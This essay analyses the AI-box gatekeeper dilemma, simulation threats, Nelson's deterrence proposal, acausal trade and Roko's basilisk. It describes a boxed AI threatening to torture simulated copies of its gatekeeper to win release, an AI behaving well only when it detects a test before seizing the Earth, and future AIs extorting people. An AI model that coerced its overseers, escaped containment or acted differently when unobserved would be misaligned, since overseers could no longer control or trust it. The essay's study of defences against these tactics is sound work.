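If the AI can fully simulate the gatekeeper, his policy on threats may spare him this threat and still not keep the AI in the box. The AI can try other messages on simulated copies of him until it finds one that works. If he would give in to only one message in a million, the AI has a 95% chance of finding one within three million tries. A gatekeeper who believes that the AI can simulate him fully therefore has the strongest reason to want a lock that he can't open alone.

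### Convincing copies and poor predictions

An AI able to make a convincing copy of the gatekeeper might still be unable to predict what the original will do, though the dilemma assumes it can. A copy could share all the gatekeeper's experiences and still decide differently if the decision depended on a small chance event in the brain. The gatekeeper might then be a copy, facing a threat that the AI made because it wrongly expected him to yield.

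Refusing is the better policy only if the AI's reading accuracy is above eH / (eH + D), the threshold from the threat game. Here D is the harm of releasing the AI, H is the suffering of all the copies it would torture, weighted by how much the gatekeeper cares about it, and e is again the chance that the AI carries out its threat.

| Harm of the torture compared with release (H/D) | Accuracy needed if the AI always follows through | Accuracy needed if it follows through 10% of the time |
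|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 times | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 times | 0.999 | 0.99 |

Where the figure in the table is below 0.5, the gatekeeper would refuse even without a rule. Someone who expects a released AI to kill everybody is probably in the top row. The rule makes a difference in the lower rows, where the gatekeeper minds the copies' suffering more than the release. If the AI always follows through and predicts with 95% accuracy, refusing is the better policy when the torture is 10 times as bad as release, but not when it is 1,000 times as bad. So pressing reset isn't always right in the middle case, though the dilemma seemed to imply that it was.

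An AI might also threaten many keepers at once without predicting any of them. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a key that would release it, and each would refuse 99% of the time. The chance that all of them refuse is about one in 23,000, so the AI has a strong reason to make the threat, and no single keeper's rule will discourage it. A keeper's refusal keeps the AI in the box only if the other 999 also refuse, so he should divide the harm of release by about 23,000 before comparing it with the harm of the torture. If each keeper were 99.99% reliable, the other 999 would all refuse about 90% of the time, and his own refusal would matter nearly as much as if he were alone. The shopkeepers were in a better position, because the gang stayed away as long as a quarter of them would refuse.

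If all 1,000 gatekeepers have to agree before the AI can leave, a single refusal keeps it in. Yudkowsky suggests committees of gatekeepers as a variant of his experiment. In one version, every member is physically able to free the AI but has the right to do so only when they all agree. That would do little against threats, since a frightened member could still release the AI alone.

### Arguments that a harmful AI could make too

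A fixed rule also has an epistemic justification, which holds even if the AI can't predict the gatekeeper at all. Suppose he thinks it 90% likely that the AI is harmless, which is odds of 9 to 1, and it then makes a case for release that he finds convincing. Bayes' rule tells him how to revise the odds:

new odds = old odds × (chance that a harmless AI would make such a case) / (chance that a harmful AI would).

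If a harmful AI could argue just as convincingly, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. The table uses invented figures.

| What the gatekeeper observes | Chance if the AI is harmless | Chance if it is harmful | Probability afterwards that it is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| A convincing case for release | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| A convincing case, if harmful AIs try harder | 40% | 80% | 82% |
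| A threat to torture copies of him | 1% | 20% | 31% |
| A pass on an independent test | 95% | 5% | 99.4% |

If harmful AIs put more effort into getting out, a convincing argument for release is a reason to trust the AI less. The AI's assurances don't help, because under Yudkowsky's rules the gatekeeper can't know whether it is honest. Even a telephone call outside the game to vouch for its honesty may be another tactic.

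Let G be the benefit of releasing a harmless AI and L the harm of releasing a harmful one. The gatekeeper should release the AI only if the odds that it is harmless are better than L to G. If L is 99 times G, he must be more than 99% confident that it is harmless, and only the independent test gives him that much confidence. The epistemic case therefore supports a rule against releasing the AI *because of what it says*. To justify never releasing it, he would also need to believe that no available test is good enough, or that he couldn't tell a good test from a bad one.

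Some arguments don't depend on the speaker's honesty. If the AI offers a proof that it is harmless, the gatekeeper can check the steps himself. But a harmful AI could offer a false proof with a flaw that he isn't clever enough to find. Suppose that a harmless AI can always supply a valid proof, and that he would miss the flaw in a false one with probability f. A proof that passes his inspection then multiplies the odds that the AI is harmless by 1/f. To raise those odds from 9:1 to 99:1, he needs f to be at most 1/11, or about 9%. He can measure how often he misses flaws that other people plant, but that is little evidence of how often he would miss flaws planted by something much cleverer.

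The rule gives up potential benefits, because nine out of ten AIs that the gatekeeper turns down in this example are harmless. Releasing the AI with no further evidence would be worth 0.9 × G − 0.1 × L. That is a loss of 9G if L is 99 times G, so refusing is much better, but a gain of 0.4G if L is only 5 times G. The gain could be something like a cure for cancer, and a gatekeeper who refused could never be sure that he hadn't prevented one. Pressing reset only in response to threats gives up less, because harmless AIs seldom make them. Using the table's figures, he would reset a harmless AI 0.9% of the time and a harmful one 2% of the time.

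*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* recommends gatekeepers with a simple morality that they don't reflect on much, or people selected for not changing their beliefs when they hear new arguments, perhaps prison guards or spies. Such a person might ignore a good independent test as readily as a bad argument. It would be better to divide the work, so that the people who talk to the AI can't release it, and the people who can release it see the test results but never talk to it. Yudkowsky's game rules out this kind of precaution. The gatekeeper can't consult anybody, and if he asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed.

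### What the gatekeeper still has to estimate

A gatekeeper who adopts the rule doesn't have to simulate the AI, but he needs to know something about it, starting with the machine's computing power, which he can learn without understanding the program. Suppose the machine could run at most 1,000 human brains in real time, and he needs ten seconds to reach the switch. The copies would suffer for less than three hours in total, whereas a million copies tortured for a thousand years each would suffer for a billion years. Even if the AI had secretly tortured copies throughout the previous month, the total would be about 82 years.

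The AI could get round this limit by threatening to torture him or his copies *after* it escapes by some other route, when it might have far more computing power. The threat is then only as credible as its chance of escaping without him. Call that chance u, and let k be the probability that it would keep its word once free. If he refuses, he expects harm of u × k × H. If he yields, he makes things worse only in the cases where it would otherwise have stayed in the box, so he expects to add (1 − u) × D. Suppose the torture would be 10 times as bad as the release, and k is one-half. Refusing is then better, even without any effect on the AI's behaviour, if

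5u < 1 − u,

which means that u has to be below one-sixth. If u is one-half, refusing is the better policy only if the AI predicts him with more than 83% accuracy. A badly built box weakens the case for refusing twice over, because it makes the threat more credible and the refusal less useful. Pressing reset brings u down to zero for this AI, unless it has left a backup somewhere or another AI with the same aims would carry out the threat on its behalf.

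The gatekeeper will find it harder to judge whether the AI responds to his policy. Its owners could let it talk to people it knows have no key, and to people it knows would never yield, and see whether it threatens them less often than anyone else. If it threatens nobody, the gatekeeper learns less, because the AI might be harmless or might be waiting for a keeper who looks weak. An AI that has bound itself to threaten everyone, whatever their policy, would defeat the strategic argument for the rule but not the epistemic one, since its threats would still be evidence that it is harmful.

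### Defensive simulations

One reader of Armstrong's post proposed that the gatekeeper answer the AI with simulations of his own. The gatekeeper commits to creating a safe superintelligent AI and having it use a large part of a galaxy's resources to simulate him in exactly this situation. Each copy that refuses to release the boxed AI will get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. These copies are meant to outnumber those the boxed AI can run on the hardware in its box, just as Dr. Evil could have filled his base with brains in vats to outnumber his threatener's copies.

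Suppose there is a 1% chance that the gatekeeper will carry out this plan and make a billion copies, and a one in a million chance that the boxed AI has made a million copies. If he weights worlds by their number of observers, the prospect of reward outweighs that of torture unless the torture is more than 10 million times as bad as the reward is good. If he applies indifference only within each world, the threshold is about 10,000 times. The proposal's author conceded that it wouldn't help someone who cares far more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness.

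The commitment also has the usual timing problem. By the time the gatekeeper has a safe superintelligence and a galaxy, the conversation is long over, and he has little reason to devote so many resources to keeping his promise. If his promise counts, so does anyone else's. Another reader imagined a person who threatens to picture your life in realistic detail and torture that version of you unless you hand over $100. A gatekeeper who feels safer after promising himself a billion copies has accepted the kind of reasoning that made him vulnerable to the AI's threat.

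### Deterring an AI that nobody has built yet

In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed using the same uncertainty against a future AI. People would publicly promise that if they ever have a friendly superintelligent AI, they will ask it to recreate the dangerous AI that might have arisen instead, with the same goals and observations, and run it until it decides whether to destroy humanity. They will switch it off if it decides to, and otherwise let it achieve its goal by harmless means. A real rogue AI that had read the promise couldn't be sure that it wasn't the recreated one.

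In Nelson's example, the AI wants only to calculate some number to 400 decimal places. Suppose it has a 99% chance of finishing if it seizes the Earth and a 95% chance if it spares humanity. Let z be its credence that it is in the test. Seizing the Earth gives it a (1 − z) × 99% chance of success, while sparing humanity gives it 95% either way, so it should spare humanity if z is above about 4%. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is much harder to deter. If sparing humanity leaves it with 1% of what it could otherwise make, z has to be above 99% to deter it, and it may not count simulated paperclips at all.

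Nelson also suggested an "Open Promise", in which people let the friendly AI work out which promise they should have made. They would then keep that promise, as long as doing so took no more than 0.001% of their resources and broke no ethical rules.

Nelson's *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012) lists many objections to his own idea. Simulating a dangerous AI may take too many resources, or may let it escape. People may lose interest in keeping the promise once they are safe. The rogue AI may be unable to conceive that it is in a simulation, or may have a policy of ignoring or retaliating against anything it regards as coercion. Nelson adds that people never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that other powerful minds may not either. In 2007 he thought the idea had a small chance of success but was perhaps worth pursuing given the stakes.

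Anyone who thinks a sensible gatekeeper would ignore an AI's simulations should expect a sensible AI to ignore Nelson's. But the two differ in credibility. A boxed AI can carry out its larger threats only if it escapes, and once the gatekeeper lets it out, it no longer needs them. Nelson's test takes place in a future where things have gone well, and the people there can run it whatever the real rogue AI would have done.

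Critics also suggested that a rogue AI could alter itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it couldn't understand such promises. This works only if the testers give up when they find such an AI. If they instead switch off every copy that tries to destroy humanity, including those that never understood the promise, the alteration makes the AI fail the test. The AI should then alter itself only if it thinks the chance that it is being tested is below the same 4%. But it would have to estimate that chance before it had read anything about Nelson.

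*Message to Any Future AI* takes up the proposal and addresses the AI directly. It argues that the AI is probably inside a simulation that tests its benevolence, and that any number of further simulations may lie outside that one. An AI that escaped one simulation therefore couldn't conclude that it had reached the real world.

All of this depends on the AI being unable to tell a test from reality, and much simpler software has told the two apart. Several car manufacturers sold engines whose software recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. An AI that could do the same would spare humanity in every simulation and seize the Earth once it was sure it wasn't in one.

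## Can a being you cannot model threaten you without ever meeting you?

Nelson hoped that people could restrain a future AI by publishing a promise for it to read. Some writers have worried about the reverse, that a future AI could threaten people alive now even though it can't send them a message.

### Influence without contact

In a game devised by Douglas Hofstadter, 20 strangers who can't communicate may each ask for a billion-dollar prize. If exactly one asks, that person gets it, and otherwise nobody does. Hofstadter thought that players who expect the others to reason as they do should each ask with a probability of one in 20. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time. No player influences another's choice, but each uses her own reasoning as a guide to theirs.

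LessWrong's *Acausal trade* extends this idea to agents who are not alike. Two agents trade acausally when each predicts what the other wants and does it, even though they cannot communicate or affect each other. They might live in separate universes, or one might live in the other's future.

Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of being in a universe suited to its own aims, where it can produce 10 units of what it values. Otherwise it is in a universe suited to the other's aims, where it can produce either 1 unit for itself or 10 for the other. Each agent expects 5.5 units if both are selfish, but 10 if each helps the other whenever it is in a universe suited to the other's aims.

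An agent would do better still if it kept everything while the other was generous. The trade therefore has several requirements:

- Each agent must think it likely enough that the other exists, and must have some idea of what it wants.
- Each must model the other well enough for its own choice to depend on the other's policy. If the other's policy had been selfish, it would have kept everything for itself.
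- Each must be able to do something that the other values.

The same dependence could support a threat. The Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* describes Alice, who has the complete source code of Bob, an agent who will exist only after her time. The code makes Bob do things she would like if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she would hate if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, reading the code gives her a reason to pay.

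### Roko's argument

In July 2010 a user called Roko posted the best-known alleged threat of this kind on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky had founded. It concerned a proposal by Yudkowsky for an AI that would pursue what humanity would want on reflection. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Such an AI would prevent an enormous amount of suffering and death, so it would want people to have built it as early and as safely as possible.
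2. People who knew about the risks to humanity could have improved the chances of this by giving all their spare income to the cause.
3. Some of them can foresee how the AI would reason. If they expected it to punish those who knew and gave less, they would give more.
4. The AI might therefore have a policy of punishing them, and might carry it out even though their donations were by then in the past.
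5. The threat can influence only people who have thought of it, so they are the ones the AI would punish. Learning of the argument would put a person in danger.

The last step gave the argument its name, Roko's basilisk, after the mythical reptile that kills with a glance.

*A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* points out that Roko concluded nobody should build an AI of this kind. Many retellings instead present his argument as an appeal for donations. When a reader objected that threats of torture would bring the developers an angry mob instead of money, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob.

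Later versions no longer assume the AI is benevolent. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* (2026), a poorly received essay that defends the threat, assumes only that the AI wants to exist in as many possible worlds as it can.

### What would the AI gain by punishing anyone?

By the time the AI exists, its potential donors have already given or not given, so punishing them would use up resources and gain nothing. An AI that followed causal decision theory would leave them alone. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle when he discussed the argument in 2014, but he didn't think it was enough on its own to defeat the argument. An agent that follows a policy-based theory would pay the hitchhiker's fare, and it might carry out a threat for similar reasons.

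A powerful AI might not apply such a theory to its own past. An AI that starts out with causal decision theory and then rewrites itself, as Soares and Fallenstein described, would take into account only predictions that the rewrite could influence, which would exclude a guess someone made in 2010. The 2026 essay replies that an AI could still raise the number of worlds in which it exists by having a policy of punishment. That may be true of an AI that already reasons this way, but it doesn't show that a capable AI would come to reason this way.

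Even an AI that could bind itself to carry out a threat would rather have people believe the threat and then use no resources on carrying it out. A potential victim would need to know a great deal about the AI to be sure it wasn't bluffing.

### How good does the victim's model have to be?

Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to fall victim to this kind of blackmail even if they tried. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* similarly argues that making a specific deal with a superintelligence would require simulating it in detail, and that a human who vaguely imagines a future AI "does not count".

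A full simulation may not be necessary. Andrew Critch, who proved the version of Löb's theorem for agents with limited computing power, argues in *Acausal normalcy* that distant agents could reach agreements with less computation by writing proofs or arguments about each other. But a proof about a program has to start from its code. Unlike Alice, who had Bob's code, someone reasoning about an AI that doesn't exist has no code to use.

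*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* answers that the only part of the AI's mind that matters is its argument for punishing people, which a human can follow as well as the AI can. If both go through the same reasoning, they should reach the same conclusion, like two calculators doing the same sum.

The essay is right that a partial model can be enough, as it was for the buyer who read one line of the seller's bidding software. But he knew that this line controlled the decision. Someone who has followed Roko's argument knows only one consideration an AI might consider relevant. The AI could work through the same argument and reject it because of something the human never thought of. The essay concedes that the human would then have been mistaken to find the argument sound.

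### Could a crude idea of a punisher be enough?

People respond to even crude ideas of a punisher. A child may stay in bed for fear of a monster underneath it, and Roko reported that the possibility of punishment had given one person terrible nightmares. If fear can change behaviour without a detailed model, perhaps the AI could exploit that fear.

Let a be the probability that a person who knows the argument helps if the AI really would punish him for not helping, and b the probability that he helps if it wouldn't. Let G be what his help is worth to the AI, and C the cost of punishing him. A policy of punishing is worth a × G − (1 − a) × C to the AI, and a policy of leaving people alone is worth b × G. Punishing is better only if

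(a − b) × G > (1 − a) × C.

Suppose the idea frightens 5% of people into helping, regardless of what the AI would actually do. Then a and b are both 0.05, and the left side is zero. The AI gets the same help either way, so it would gain nothing by punishing the other 95%. Similarly, the child's fear of the monster keeps him in bed regardless of what any monster would do.

The formula doesn't require the human to be a good predictor, however. If a were 0.051 and b 0.050, punishing would be worthwhile as long as the resources it took were worth less to the AI than about 0.1% of the value of a person's help. A superintelligence might need that few resources to punish someone. Coarse modelling could therefore be enough in principle, as it was for the hitchhiker's driver. But a has to be greater than b, so people's expectations must depend at least slightly on what the AI would really do.

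It is hard to see how people's expectations could depend on a future AI's policy. The driver can see the traveller's face, and the traveller's intentions affect her expression. Nobody today can observe anything that a future AI's policy has affected. People can study what kinds of AI their contemporaries are likely to build, but this resembles the statistical forecasts in Neal's version of Newcomb's problem. They may learn which policies are common without their expectations depending on any particular AI's policy.

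The remaining possibility is shared reasoning, in which a person's conclusion and the AI's decision are outputs of the same calculation. In that case, a and b could differ. This is hard to rule out completely, but people who have studied Roko's argument disagree about what the AI would do, so they can't all be reproducing its decision, and none of them can tell whether their own reasoning reproduces it.

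The modelling objection may not protect AI systems from each other. A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agreed that acausal threats probably don't work between humans and AIs, but worried about what would happen once AIs exist. Two AIs might model each other far better than any human models either of them.

### Rival beings and the policy of ignoring them

A person who wants to avoid punishment also has to consider AIs that would punish him *for* helping. A reader called Interstice suggested that many possible AIs would compete for influence over humans, and that each would have a reason to threaten anyone who helped a rival. Suppose one AI will torture the person with probability p if he doesn't help, and another will torture him equally badly with probability q if he does. The threats then give him a reason to help or refuse only to the extent that p and q differ.

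*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* makes two replies. First, the basilisk would originate on Earth, perhaps within a few decades, so these AIs are not arbitrary possibilities from anywhere in the universe. That leaves fewer AIs to consider, but people on Earth could build ones with opposite demands. Second, AIs clever enough to compete in this way should also be clever enough to cooperate. But they might agree not to threaten anyone. Critch expects distant civilisations to favour norms about respecting boundaries and obtaining consent, although he doesn't think AIs would automatically obey them. The essay objects that AIs might exclude humans from such norms, as humans exclude the animals they eat. Even then, a person would have to guess what the AIs had agreed to demand.

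The essay's final argument is that the torture could be severe enough to outweigh everything else, so a rational person who had already thought deeply about the basilisk would help to speed up AI development. But making both punishments a thousand times worse raises the stakes equally on both sides, which gives someone who can't tell whether p or q is larger no reason to help. Hastening AI development could also do harm whether or not any basilisk ever exists.

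In 2010, Yudkowsky advised accepting acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignoring all acausal blackmail. If people never help because of the threat, the AI has no motive to punish them. A threatener can usually respond by committing itself to ignore refusals, but this is much weaker here, because it works only if the victim learns of the commitment, and a future AI can't show it to him. However, according to the Alignment Forum, nobody has formally described an equilibrium without blackmail. No one has formally shown that the policy-based decision theories would give in, either.

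Someone who thinks about the basilisk for months and then does nothing gives the AI no more reason to punish them than someone who never took it seriously, because the AI's incentive depends on whether people help it. This answers the worry some people have that they thought about the basilisk for too long before deciding to ignore it.

### How the boxed AI differs

The AI that threatened to torture copies of its gatekeeper was talking to the gatekeeper, but someone who fears the basilisk has to imagine both sides of the conversation.

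| | Boxed AI | Future AI |
|---|---|---|
| How the victim learns of the threat | The AI tells him | He works it out himself |
| How he learns what the AI wants | The AI tells him | He guesses |
| How the AI learns his answer | He gives it during the conversation | It relies on whatever records survive |
| What the AI can still gain when he answers | Its release | An earlier or more likely creation, if his choice depends on its policy |
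| What it can gain by punishing him afterwards | Nothing, unless others will hear of it | Nothing |

The gatekeeper knows that the AI exists, and he can test whether it threatens people who are known to refuse. The AI may also have learned enough about him to predict his answer. None of this is true of the future AI, which may also have to reconstruct its victim after his death. *Roko's basilisk*, a RationalWiki article, says it is doubtful that enough information about him would survive, and that the punishment wouldn't threaten someone who doesn't regard a simulated copy as himself.

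### Why Yudkowsky deleted the post

Yudkowsky replied to Roko with an angry comment, and within four hours he had deleted the post and its discussion. He then banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. The ban attracted far more attention than the post had, and because users couldn't discuss the argument there, many outsiders assumed that those users believed it. The Alignment Forum says that most users rejected it. RationalWiki, which is hostile to LessWrong, agrees that neither the forum nor Yudkowsky endorsed the argument, but adds that some users took it seriously and found it very distressing.

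In his later account, Yudkowsky said it had never occurred to him that Roko's original scenario might be right. He thought it obvious that an AI acting on humanity's considered wishes would not torture people for failing to help create it. But he feared that some unknown variant might work, and he thought nobody would benefit from reading about it. He was angry that Roko, who thought he had found an idea that could lead to people's torture, had immediately published it. Yudkowsky admitted that he should have made clear that he didn't believe the scenario, and he called deleting the post "a huge mistake".

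His 2010 comment mostly fits this account but sounds more alarmed. He wrote that thinking about a blackmailer in enough detail was the only thing that could give it a motive to follow through, and that Roko's post may have increased that motive. He also doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew the necessary detail, and wasn't sure he did himself. In 2014 he added that he knew of further obstacles to the threat but wouldn't describe them in case somebody found a way around them. Other people can't assess those obstacles, so they have to judge the argument by the objections he and others have made public.
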